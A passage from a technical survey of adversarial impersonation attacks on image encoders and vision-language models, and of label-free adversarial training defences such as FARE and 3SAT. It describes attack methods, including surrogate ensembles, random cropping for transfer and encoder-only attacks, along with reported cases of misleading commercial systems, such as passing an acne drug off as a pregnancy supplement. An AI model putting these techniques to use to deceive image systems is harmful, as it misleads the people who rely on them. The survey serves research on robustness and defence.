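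Across all nine encoders, the rank correlation between overlap risk and the impersonation rate is about 0.59 at both 3 and 10 attack steps, and −0.07 at 50 steps. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship. Petrov and Kwiatkowska estimated overlap risk with a 10-step attack, which may partly explain why it correlates better with the success of short attacks than long ones. With only nine encoders, a correlation of 0.59 could be due to chance.

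Some of the mismatch may come from the test conditions. The label-free measures used steps of 0.001 and random pairs from PASS, a varied collection of photographs without people. The impersonation test used only images of cats and dogs, and possibly larger steps. The measures also don't depend on where the probe's boundary lies. An encoder's classes may be separated by margins that are narrow compared with the distances between individual images, so that a partial move toward the target is enough to change the label. Petrov and Kwiatkowska leave measures that better predict downstream robustness to future work.

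### A generator aimed at one image

In May 2026, Lei and colleagues reported much higher targeted success rates, in many cases 100%, using their trained generator. They train it to minimize the following loss, where $x$ is the original image, $\hat{x}$ the altered image and $t$ the threat image:

$$2\,\|f(\hat{x}) - f(t)\|_2 + \|\hat{x} - x\|_2$$

The factor of 2 sets the weight given to a closer match relative to a smaller change in the picture. Raising it to 5 increased the success rate in one test from 98.25% to 100%, but made the changes noticeable.

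Lei and colleagues attacked ten ResNet-18 encoders, each trained with a different method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes of animals and vehicles. One method, SupCon, uses class labels, although they describe all ten as self-supervised. They built classifiers on each encoder for three datasets: CIFAR-10 itself, STL10, which has similar classes, and ANIMALS10, which has ten kinds of animal. They also varied the generator's training images to imitate an attacker who doesn't have the victim's data. The table gives the average success rate over the ten encoders.

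| Generator trained on | CIFAR-10 classifier | STL10 classifier | ANIMALS10 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 93.35% | 60.83% |
| STL10 | 99.31% | 94.79% | 88.63% |
| ANIMALS10 | 99.43% | 95.43% | 97.74% |

The 60.83% is an average of very different results. With a generator trained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 98.3% of ANIMALS10 images against SupCon, but on 26.7% against MoCo v2 and 21.2% against MoCo v3. When Lei and colleagues trained the generator on ANIMALS10 instead, the rates against the same MoCo encoders rose to 99.98% and 91.2%, respectively. The low rates therefore came mainly from training the generator on unsuitable images, and don't show that the MoCo encoders resist impersonation. U-PGD doesn't have this weakness because it computes a new perturbation for each image.

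The attack also works on CLIP, a larger encoder that OpenAI trained on images with captions. Lei and colleagues measured success rates of 68% to 100% on it, depending on the datasets. In an image-search test on the ten original encoders, average success rates ranged from 80% to nearly 100%.

### Why the two sets of rates are hard to compare

The generator achieved a 100% success rate for MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10, and U-PGD achieved 76.4% in the cat-and-dog test. The tests differ in so many ways that these figures are weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

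The size of the permitted change is the largest unknown, because Lei and colleagues bound the perturbation by ε but don't give its value. They also used one threat image for all their main results, while Petrov and Kwiatkowska gave each source image a target from a collection of thousands. A single threat image might happen to be easy to imitate, so Lei and colleagues tried nine more against SupCon. The average rates ranged from 84% for a butterfly to 100% for a sheep, so the choice of image matters somewhat but doesn't explain the high rates.

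Lei and colleagues' classifiers also have fewer classes than Petrov and Kwiatkowska's probes, ten rather than a thousand. With fewer classes, an attacked image is less likely to be assigned to a class that is neither its original class nor the target.

Lei and colleagues count an attack as successful when the classifier gives the attacked image the same label as the threat image, whatever that label is. Their additional threat images include an elephant, a butterfly and a spider, none of which has a class in CIFAR-10 or STL10. A CIFAR-10 classifier has to mislabel the spider, perhaps as a frog, and the attack succeeds if it also labels the attacked image a frog. This is good evidence that the attacker can make two images look the same to a classifier. But someone who wants to pass as a particular class also needs the classifier to label the threat image correctly, which the cat-and-dog test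 requires.

Lei and colleagues' formula also includes images that already belonged to the target class. In the runs where an ANIMALS10 classifier gave every image the same label, that label was right for about 6.5% of them. So if all the images in that class kept their label, the 21.2% success rate for MoCo v3 corresponds to about 16% of the images that had to change class. At rates close to 100%, this correction makes almost no difference.

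Lei and colleagues tested no adversarially trained encoders, so their results don't show how well adversarial training would defend against a generator.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska presented a targeted attack on pretrained encoders in 2022. Lei and colleagues don't cite it, and their claim to have made the first such attack is too broad. Their contributions are the generator and the tests across several datasets and image search, and a claim limited to these would be easier to defend.

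### High error rates without a chosen target

Several better-known results for shared encoders come from untargeted attacks. One of these attacks is AdvEncoder, in which Zhou and colleagues add the same noise pattern to every image. They train the pattern to push representations away from the originals and to change fine texture, which neural networks rely on heavily.

The tests covered fourteen training methods, with classifiers for four datasets. For encoders trained on ImageNet, the average success rate ranged from 67% for SupCon to 83% for W-MSE. For encoders trained on CIFAR-10, it ranged from 61% for MoCo v2 to 88% for SupCon. SupCon was therefore the least vulnerable method when trained on ImageNet but the most vulnerable when trained on CIFAR-10. A second version of the attack, which covers 3% of the image with a visible patch, had average success rates from 78% to 95%.

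Suppose an untargeted attack makes a ten-class classifier wrong on 72% of images. If the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each of those classes receives 8% of the images. If nearly all the errors fall into a single class, that class receives most of the 72%. AdvEncoder seems closer to the second case, since Zhou and colleagues found that the attacked images cluster together in representation space, away from all the normal ones. But the attacker doesn't choose where the cluster forms, so someone who wants the altered images classified as dogs may find that they are all classified as trucks.

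Two results for BYOL, a training method without negatives, show how far apart the two kinds of success can be. Zhou and colleagues' noise pattern fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier on a BYOL encoder in 90% of cases. In Lei and colleagues' test of a single noise pattern aimed at the threat image, only 1.3% of CIFAR-10 images got the threat image's label on a BYOL encoder of the same design. About 10% of the images should have had that label with no attack at all, so the pattern must have driven most of them out of the class it was meant to push them into. (The two teams trained their patterns on different images and may have used different budgets, but a gap this large is unlikely to come from that alone.)

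Ban and Dong, in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, also computed one untargeted pattern for all images, but designed it for encoders that a developer later fine-tunes. They had noticed that fine-tuning changes a network's early layers least, so their attack makes the first layer's units respond as strongly as possible, hoping the effect will survive fine-tuning. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, the best version of the attack produced average error rates across ten downstream datasets of 72.2% and 77.8% for two SimCLR encoders and 95.3% for MAE.

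These figures count every misclassified test image, including those the classifier would have got wrong without the attack. They also vary widely between tasks. For the larger SimCLR encoder, the error rate was 95% on a dataset of pet breeds but 11% on house numbers, where the attack can have had little effect.

MAE was by far the most vulnerable encoder in Ban and Dong's main tests, but it had the lowest impersonation rates in the cat-and-dog test at 3 and 10 steps. The results aren't directly comparable, because the two teams used different sizes of MAE and Ban and Dong attacked fine-tuned models. They are consistent with the idea that disrupting an encoder's output and steering it are different problems. A strong response in the first layer can disrupt all the later layers without bringing the image closer to a chosen target.

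An untargeted error rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the impersonation rate. For the same set of attacked images, none originally in the target's class, the share classified as the target can't exceed the share misclassified. But an impersonator computes different perturbations, usually a new one for each image, so the impersonation rate may be higher than the error rate from a shared noise pattern meant only to cause errors.

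### Self-supervised and supervised encoders compared

If self-supervised training made encoders generally harder to attack, developers could reduce the risk of impersonation simply by choosing a self-supervised encoder. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders with one trained with labels. They ran a range of attacks, some computing a separate pattern for each image and others using a single pattern for the whole dataset, and averaged each encoder's ImageNet accuracy across the attacks.

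| Encoder | Accuracy without attack | Average accuracy under attack | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 40.5% | 46% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 38.9% | 48% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 37.0% | 48% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 36.5% | 49% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 32.1% | 53% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 34.5% | 55% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 34.2% | 55% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 32.6% | 57% |

Çağatan and colleagues write that the self-supervised encoders were consistently more robust than the supervised one. Their figures support this for five of the seven. DINO's accuracy fell by the same proportion as the supervised encoder's, and SwAV's fell by more. The supervised encoder was still right more often under attack than SimCLR, DINO or SwAV. The self-supervised encoders' advantage also shrank or disappeared in tests of finding objects in photographs and outlining them.

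Accuracy under attack can't be converted into an impersonation rate, because it measures how many images lost their correct label, not which labels they got instead. An encoder would have the same accuracy whether its attacked cat images were all classified as dogs, as the attacker intended, or as various unrelated objects.

The substitution could be misleading for MoCo v3, which kept the most accuracy in Çağatan and colleagues' comparison but had one of the highest impersonation rates in the cat-and-dog test, 90.2% after 50 steps. However, Çağatan and colleagues' comparison used a ResNet-50 version, while Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested a small transformer version. When Çağatan and colleagues tried a transformer of similar size to the ResNet-50, its accuracy fell by 61%, more than that of any encoder in the table. Either the network design or the type of attack could therefore explain the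 difference. Separating the two would require running the impersonation test on the ResNet-50 version.

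## Attacks when the attacker does not have the exact encoder

In the impersonation tests so far, the attacker computed each attack on the encoder that the private classifier used. Often that isn't possible, because a company may keep its encoder secret or retrain a public one for its own task. The attacker can still compute the attack on a similar encoder, called a surrogate, and submit the altered image to the company's system. An attack that fools that system too is said to transfer.

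### Why an attack can transfer

Transfer is easiest to understand for two encoders that hold the same information in different arrangements. Suppose the second encoder's representation of any image is the first one's multiplied by a fixed matrix $A$. If an attack on the first encoder leaves an error $e$ between the attacked cat's representation and the dog's, the error on the second encoder is $Ae$, and

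$$\|Ae\| \le \|A\| \, \|e\|$$

where $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can lengthen a vector. If $A$ only rotates the representations, the error has the same length on both encoders. The attacker doesn't need to know $A$.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two networks compute the same function through linearly related representations, any change to the pixels affects both outputs equally. It also proves that a change that works when added directly to one network's internal representation would usually do little when added to the other's. With 2,048 dimensions and a random rotation between the networks, the change would typically keep about 2% of its effect. The pixel result applies to impersonation because the attacker uses representations to choose the change but makes it in the pixels.

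Real encoders are never related this neatly. Still, encoders trained on similar tasks and photographs probably learn many of the same features, such as fur or wheels, and a perturbation that imitates one of those features can affect them all. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and computed noise patterns to make them assign images to a chosen class. The patterns worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers not used to compute them. This is close to the best case for an attacker, because the classifiers shared their design, training images and labels.

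### Transfer between self-supervised encoders

Lei and colleagues varied the training method. They trained their generator against one encoder, then used its perturbations to attack CIFAR-10 classifiers built on eight others. Their published averages include the encoder the generator was trained against, where the success rate is always 100%, so the third column below leaves it out.

| Surrogate | Published average | Average over the other eight | Lowest | Highest |
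|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 82.71% | 80.6% | 19.59% | 99.87% |
| MoCo v2 | 81.39% | 79.1% | 42.52% | 99.43% |
| SupCon | 78.85% | 76.2% | 54.49% | 99.27% |
| SwAV | 61.22% | 56.4% | 3.61% | 93.30% |

The correction is small, and the attack still succeeded more than half the time for 27 of the 32 pairs. The spread within each row matters more. The lowest success rate, 3.61%, is for an attack computed on SwAV and used against VIbCReg, a method that discourages redundancy among the numbers in a representation. That is below the roughly 10% of images that would get the target's label without any attack.

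Transfer also depends on which encoder is the surrogate and which is the victim. Perturbations computed on SimCLR succeeded 98% of the time against MoCo v2, but those computed on MoCo v2 succeeded only 80% of the time against SimCLR. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's training method can't tell in advance which surrogate will work best, but can download several and submit one image from each. For every victim in the test, at least one of the four surrogates other than the victim itself succeeded at least 68% of the time, and the best surrogate averaged 93%.

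All these encoders were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, so the results don't show how well the attack transfers to other architectures or to encoders trained on different images.

### When the developer fine-tunes the encoder

Lei and colleagues fine-tuned six encoders together with a classifier for STL10 and then attacked the fine-tuned encoders. The success rates, averaged over three sets of training images for the generator, were between 99.23% and 100% for five encoders and 84.26% for the sixth, ReSSL.

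Fine-tuning can lower the attack's success rate. With a generator trained on CIFAR-10, the success rate against ReSSL was 98.93% when the developer left the encoder unchanged and 70.65% after fine-tuning. With a generator trained on ANIMALS10, the rate fell only from 100% to 97.14%.

Lei and colleagues say the rates are high because fine-tuning barely changes the encoder's weights, but they don't report measuring the change. Gupta and colleagues provide some indirect support from language models. They fine-tuned one model on three datasets, and the resulting versions still had very similar representations, with average cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

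The fine-tuning test was also fairly easy for the attacker. The encoders were trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes resemble STL10's, so they may have needed little adjustment. The test also excluded BYOL, W-MSE and MoCo v3, the three encoders that had best resisted the CIFAR-10 generator on STL10 before fine-tuning. Retraining an encoder for longer on very different images, such as X-rays, might disrupt the attack more.

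### Vision-language models and their encoders

Many people now use image encoders through vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text. The encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small connecting network converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. An attacker who makes the encoder represent a cat as a dog can therefore expect the language model to describe a dog.

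Sometimes the attacker does have the exact encoder, because the target model uses a public one. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), the open models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same public version of OpenAI's CLIP encoder. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 have their own encoders.

Attacking the encoder alone also takes much less time and memory than attacking the whole model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) compared the two attacks on a small version of Qwen2.5-VL, whose encoder holds 18% of its parameters. The encoder attack took about 100 seconds on a single high-end graphics processor. The attack on the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without succeeding, so the encoder attack may be more than 12 times faster. Across two models, the encoder attack used 13% to 16% of the processor's memory, compared with 44% to 47%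 for the full attack. The gap grows with the size of the language model, because a version of Qwen with 72 billion parameters uses the same encoder.

### Several surrogates and altered copies

When a commercial system's encoder is unknown, attackers usually compute one perturbation using several surrogate encoders. They average the gradients, which favours changes that work on all the surrogates over changes that exploit a peculiarity of one.

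A simplified calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose each encoder's gradient is the sum of a part that all encoders share and a part of its own, where all these parts have equal length and are at right angles to each other. The average gradient of $k$ surrogates then has this cosine similarity to the gradient of an encoder the attacker has never seen:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(1 + 1/k)}}$$

The value is 0.50 for one surrogate, 0.58 for two and 0.67 for eight, and it can never exceed 0.71. The limit exists because adding surrogates cancels out more of their individual peculiarities but provides no information about the victim's.

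*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that have to respect price limits, reports a similar flattening. Against GPT-4o, attacks computed on a single surrogate succeeded 13% or 16% of the time, those on two surrogates 41%, and those on four 45%. (The study calls these figures rounded and descriptive.)

Randomly cropping or resizing the current image at each step of the attack, before passing it to the surrogates, helps for much the same reason. It favors perturbations that work across many versions of the image over those that depend on exact pixel positions. This tolerance is useful to the attacker because commercial systems may resize images or divide them into patches differently from the surrogates.

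An attack that uses several encoders can still fail. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tested a range of attacks on 100 image pairs with a budget of 16 levels out of 255. Against GPT-5, attacks that used a single encoder succeeded 2% to 4% of the time, and three that used several encoders succeeded 2% to 6% of the time. Two others, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, reached 96% and 92%. M-Attack relies on random cropping, and FOA-Attack also matches the representations of individual image patches. The attacks differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either technique.

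### Tests on commercial systems

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (May 2026) showed in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that fairly old techniques can mislead widely used commercial systems. They brought an image's representation close to a target's on several public CLIP encoders, randomly altering the image during the process, and submitted the result to systems whose encoders they didn't know. Their usual budget was 8 levels out of 255, or about 0.03. This is smaller than either budget in Petrov and Kwiatkowska's tests, but they ran the attack for 15,000 steps instead of 50.

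Their closest equivalent to an impersonation test used photographs of ten public figures. They altered each photograph nine times, once towards each of the other people, and asked four systems who was in the picture. They left out Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 because those models decline to identify people.

| System | Named the chosen person | Did not name the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 49 of 90 (54%) | 86 of 90 (96%) |
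| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 44 of 90 (49%) | 79 of 90 (88%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32 of 90 (36%) | 86 of 90 (96%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 of 90 (22%) | 76 of 90 (84%) |

The attack nearly always kept the systems from identifying the real person, but it much less often made them identify the chosen one. With a budget of 4 levels, they almost never named the chosen person. More steps usually raised the success rate, but against Gemini it peaked at about 10,000 steps and then fell slightly, perhaps because the attack had begun to exploit peculiarities of the surrogates.

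In another test, Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-known historical events to match the phrase "fake news", then asked six systems five times per photograph whether the event was real. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called the events fake in all 40 answers, Grok in 39, GPT 5.4 and Llama in 27 each, Qwen in 19 and Claude in 15. These figures are weaker evidence of impersonation because some systems may have called a photograph fake after detecting the tampering. When asked, several could pick out the altered version of an image by its visible noise.

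Other cases involved only one or two images. Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to resemble a prenatal supplement. Five of the six systems described the pictured product as safe to take during pregnancy in all five attempts, and only Gemini identified the drug. Because the packaging had prominent text, this attack needed a budget of 32 levels, which is large enough to be visible in many pictures.

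Text was also the main obstacle for Zhang and colleagues. When they altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every system. Altering the whole screenshot worked on some systems, but not when the question directed them to the article's text. Long answers could reveal the attack. For example, Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes and praised their "Air Jordan styling". The attacker had used Air Jordans as the target.

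Zhang and colleagues regard their success rates as lower bounds, since an attacker can test many images in private and publish only one that works. That is reasonable for a persistent attacker, but the rates may not be representative of ordinary pictures because the researchers chose the images by hand.

### Why the systems differ

These tests show that impersonation is a practical threat outside the laboratory, but they can't show why one system resists better than another. Claude's resistance is the clearest example. In *SGHA-Attack* (2026), two attacks fooled the older Claude 3.5 in 52% and 67% of cases but produced the chosen target in only 7% and 26%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found similarly low success rates on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 9% for M-Attack and 20% for FOA-Attack.

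Claude's encoder may differ more from CLIP than the others do. Its developer may have trained it on attacked images, or the system may process images in a way that damages the perturbation. The language model may also be better at detecting that something is wrong. Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations are true without knowing how the system works, and more than one may be.

Some of the apparent resistance also came from the choice of attack. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy designed one that covers parts of the image, measures how an open model's answers change, and concentrates the perturbation where they change most. It succeeded in 64% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying that system beforehand. A developer who had tested only M-Attack would have thought the system far safer than it was.

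Reported success rates also depend on how success is defined. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted an attack as successful if descriptions of the attacked image and the target scored at least 0.3 on an automated measure of similarity. By that standard, M-Attack succeeded against GPT-5 in 96% of cases, but GPT-5's description matched all three of the target's keywords in only 24%. A classifier's label leaves less room for interpretation. A laboratory test can also keep the classifier, images and attack the same while changing only how the encoder was trained.

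## How encoders are adversarially trained without labels

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give attacked images their correct labels. Encoders trained on unlabelled images have no such labels, so researchers had to find another training target.

### The min-max objective

With labels, adversarial training solves two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell(x+\delta, \, y; \, \theta)$$

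Here θ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its label, δ for the perturbation and ℓ for the training loss. The inner maximization is an attack, which looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss the most. The outer minimization changes the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, write a version without labels, in which the clean image takes the place of $y$:

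$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell(x+\delta, \, x; \, \theta)$$

The loss is now high when the encoder represents the attacked image differently from the clean one. In its simplest form, a training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of unlabelled images.
2. Run a short gradient attack on each image, using the encoder's current weights.
3. Compute the representations of the clean and attacked images.
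4. Adjust the weights to bring each attacked image's representation closer to the clean one's.

The program has to repeat the attack at every training step, because the weights keep changing and an old perturbation may no longer fool the encoder. This is slow because a five-step attack runs the encoder forwards and backwards five extra times per image before each weight update. Attacks used in training are therefore usually short, and an encoder that withstands them may still be vulnerable to longer ones.

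Used alone, this procedure would ruin the encoder, because the easiest way to give an attacked image the same representation as the clean one is to give every image the same representation. Such an encoder would be perfectly robust but useless, a failure known as collapse. Training must therefore also keep the representations of different images apart. Contrastive methods do this with negatives. Other methods add an ordinary self-supervised loss or tie the encoder's representations to those of an existing encoder.

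### Each image as its own class

*Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) replaces the label with the image's identity. Its method, RoCL, takes two random views of a photograph and alters one to raise the contrastive loss, so that the encoder confuses it with a different photograph. The encoder is then trained with the attacked version and the other view as positives for the clean view, using a loss that pulls all three together and away from other photographs. A further term pulls the attacked version directly towards the other view.

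The idea of training robust networks without any labels slightly predates the work of Kim and colleagues, who called theirs the first attempt. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed maximizing the mutual information between the representations of clean and attacked images, a measure of how much one reveals about the other.

In RoCL the negatives also give the inner attack a direction. Let $s_+$ be the similarity between the attacked view and its positive, and $s_k$ its similarity to the $k$-th negative. The gradient of the contrastive loss with respect to the pixels is then:

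$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_k p_k \, (\nabla s_k - \nabla s_+), \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The attack moves the image away from its positive and towards the negatives, especially those that already resemble it. With a temperature τ of 0.2, a negative with similarity 0.5 has about seven times the weight of one with similarity 0.1. If the batch contains a cat, a fox and many trucks, the attack moves the cat mainly towards the fox. The attack therefore tends to move an image towards others that the encoder could plausibly confuse with it, even though nobody has chosen a target.

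### Pairs, batches and fine detail

ACL (Jiang and colleagues, 2020) attacks both views of a photograph, but later papers disagree about how. Fan and colleagues describe a joint attack, in which the two perturbations together raise the loss between the two altered views. *3SAT* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula in which each perturbation moves one view away from its own clean version, independently of the other. In both accounts, ACL computes two perturbations per photograph. It trains the encoder to match the two clean views with each other and the two attacked views with each other.

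ACL also keeps separate sets of normalization layers for clean and attacked images. These layers rescale the numbers inside the network, and anyone using the encoder must pick one set. Fang and colleagues tried this design in their own method on CIFAR-10. A classifier using the clean-image layers correctly labeled 85.7% of clean images but only 15.6% of attacked ones. With the attacked-image layers, the accuracies were 72.4% and 38.4%, respectively.

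In *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples* (2020), Ho and Vasconcelos altered all the images in a batch together. They used the attacked images as difficult training examples, mainly to make the encoder more accurate.

Fan and colleagues objected to attacking the random views because a view may show only a small crop of the photograph, whereas a real attacker alters the whole picture. Their method, AdvCL, attacks the original photograph and compares the attacked version with two clean views. It also adds a fourth version that contains only fine detail, made by removing the photograph's low spatial frequencies, which carry gradual changes in brightness and colour. They cite earlier findings that attackers concentrate their changes in fine detail and that networks rely on it to recognize new images.

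AdvCL also creates labels by grouping the training images according to their representations under an existing encoder, then trains the new encoder to predict each image's group. Fan and colleagues added this step because an encoder that can match altered copies of one image doesn't necessarily separate the classes a later user cares about.

### Inner attacks without negatives

Some self-supervised methods, such as BYOL and SimSiam, use no negatives, so their loss is only a distance between two representations of the same photograph. In *Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), Kim, Ha and colleagues argued that an untargeted inner attack can be ineffective for these methods.

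The gradient formula above helps to explain why. Without negatives, only the term that reduces $s_+$ remains, so the attack moves the image away from its positive in the quickest direction. A representation has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and most directions away from a cat don't lead to another kind of object. The attacked cat may land in a region with no real photographs. The outer step then trains the encoder to resist a change that wouldn't have made a classifier mistake the cat for any particular object.

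Kim, Ha and colleagues used a targeted attack instead. For each image, their method selects a similar image on which the encoder is uncertain, as measured by entropy, and moves the attacked image towards it. They reported large gains in robustness for methods without negatives and smaller but consistent gains for contrastive methods. This fits their argument, because attacks on contrastive methods can already move images towards negatives.

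Their inner attack resembles an impersonation attack, except that the training program picks a target image similar to the original, while an impersonator picks whichever class they want. Training on cat images altered to pass as foxes might help less against an attacker who wants a cat to pass as a truck.

Fang and colleagues got good results from an untargeted attack without negatives, so the problem isn't universal. Their method, 3SAT, builds on BYOL. It attacks the original photograph, as AdvCL does, and the outer step reduces the distance between the clean and attacked versions. These are so alike that the encoder can collapse early in training to bring them together. 3SAT therefore gives the adversarial part of the loss a weight that starts at zero and rises steadily. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, keeping the weight at zero for the first 200 of 1,000 passes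 through the data raised accuracy from 51.1% to 57.9% on clean images and from 25.0% to 28.0% on attacked ones. Fang and colleagues don't compare 3SAT with the targeted method, so a targeted inner attack might improve it further.

In the table, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two views of a photograph $x$, and $x_h$ is its fine detail. ℓ is the contrastive loss, $d$ is a distance between representations, and $t$ is a target image.

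| Method | Inner attack | Image it alters |
|---|---|---|
| RoCL | $\max_\delta \, \ell(x_1 + \delta, \, x_2)$ | One view |
| ACL, as Fan and colleagues describe it | $\max_{\delta_1, \delta_2} \, \ell(x_1 + \delta_1, \, x_2 + \delta_2)$ | Both views |
| Ho and Vasconcelos | Maximize the sum of ℓ over the batch | All images in the batch together |
| AdvCL | $\max_\delta \, \ell(x_1, \, x_2, \, x + \delta, \, x_h)$ | The original photograph |
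| 3SAT | $\max_\delta \, d(x, \, x + \delta)$ | The original photograph |
| Kim, Ha and colleagues | $\min_\delta \, d(x + \delta, \, t)$ | A view, moved towards a target |

### Robust accuracy and its cost on small images

Researchers usually judge these encoders by robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that a classifier still labels correctly. Fang and colleagues collected CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong untargeted attacks. Each label-free result in the table comes from a linear classifier trained on clean images on top of a frozen encoder. The last row shows results for a network trained adversarially with labels throughout.

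| Method | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 2020 | 77.9% | 26.1% |
| ACL | 2020 | 79.3% | 37.6% |
| AdvCL | 2021 | 73.2% | 37.5% |
| DynACL | 2023 | 77.4% | 45.0% |
| 3SAT | 2025 | 89.1% | 49.7% |
| Supervised adversarial training | 2021 | 84.6% | 55.5% |

The results up to 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much robustness figures depend on the test. The RoCL paper reported robustness comparable to strong supervised methods, but in this comparison its robust accuracy is less than half the supervised figure. Fan and colleagues reported that AdvCL beat earlier label-free methods by 3.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. In this comparison it does no better than ACL there, although it leads by 12 points on STL10. DynACL's improvement came from varying the strength of the random cropping and colour changes during training.

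All the older methods also substantially reduce accuracy on ordinary images. According to Fang and colleagues, contrastive encoders without adversarial training generally exceed 90% on CIFAR-10, so the older methods lose at least 11 points. 3SAT loses far less and trains in 14 hours on one graphics card, compared with 29 for DynACL and 105 for AdvCL.

Fang and colleagues claim that 3SAT is the first self-supervised method to beat the best supervised adversarial training, with a robust accuracy of 66.8% after the whole encoder is trained further on attacked images with labels. With a frozen encoder, 3SAT stays about 6 points below the supervised network. Encoders trained with 3SAT do seem to need fewer labels, since adversarial retraining with labels for only 1% of the images gave 52.3%. Every earlier method in the comparison reached between 45% and 51% after retraining with all the labels.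 The 66.8% result is so much higher that it deserves an independent check.

None of these tests measures impersonation, because AutoAttack is untargeted. It also uses the classifier to compute the attack.

### Fine-tuning CLIP towards its original representations

Training a large encoder adversarially from the start would be very expensive. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, instead continued the training of OpenAI's published CLIP encoder for two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. Their method, FARE, uses no labels. It keeps a frozen copy $f_0$ of the original encoder and trains a new version $f$ to solve:

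$$\min_f \; \sum_x \; \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \|f(x') - f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The new encoder must give the attacked image the same representation that the original encoder gives the clean image. This also prevents collapse, because the original encoder is frozen and gives different images different representations. The permitted changes to an image include no change at all, so a low loss means that clean images keep nearly the same representations as before. A developer can then swap the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest of it.

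Training would also limit impersonation if it ensured that no permitted change could move any image's new representation further than η from its original one. An attacked cat would then stay within η of the cat's original representation, and the clean dog photograph would stay within η of the dog's. If the two originals were a distance $D$ apart, the new representations would be at least $D - 2\eta$ apart. With $D$ = 10 and η = 2, at least 60% of the distance would remain. FARE doesn't guarantee this limit, because it only lowers the average loss on its training images and estimates that loss with a 10-step attack.

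An earlier method, TeCoA, fine-tunes CLIP with ImageNet's labels. CLIP can classify a picture without a trained classifier by comparing the picture's representation with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat", and TeCoA trains it to match attacked images to the phrases for their ImageNet classes. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that this can distort the representations of everything outside those classes. TeCoA's loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, so the lengths can drift, which is a problem for vision-language models that use the full vector.

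They tested both methods with training budgets of 2 and 4 levels out of 255. The accuracy columns below are averages over 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning. The last column shows results for a targeted attack on LLaVA, a vision-language model, with each encoder installed in turn.

| Encoder (training budget) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under untargeted attack, 4/255 | Successful targeted attacks, 4/255 |
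|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 150 of 150 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 60.0% | 27.0% | 5 of 150 |
| FARE (2/255) | 67.0% | 20.5% | 3 of 150 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 54.2% | 31.9% | 0 of 150 |
| FARE (4/255) | 61.1% | 32.4% | 0 of 150 |

With a budget of 2/255, the targeted attack again succeeded every time against the original CLIP and never against the fine-tuned encoders. *Sim-CLIP* (2024), which uses a similar label-free method, reports the same drop in attack success rate, from 100% to 0%, at 4/255.

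The targeted attack tried to control LLaVA's written answer rather than match the representation of a target image. The attacker had access to the whole model and ran 10,000 steps to make it output a chosen sentence, such as an instruction to sell one's stocks. An attempt counted as a success only if that sentence appeared word for word. Making a cat look like a dog to a classifier is much easier, so an encoder could pass this test and still be open to impersonation. The budgets are also small. Even the larger one, 4/255, is less than a third of the smaller budget that Petrov and Kwiatkowska used.

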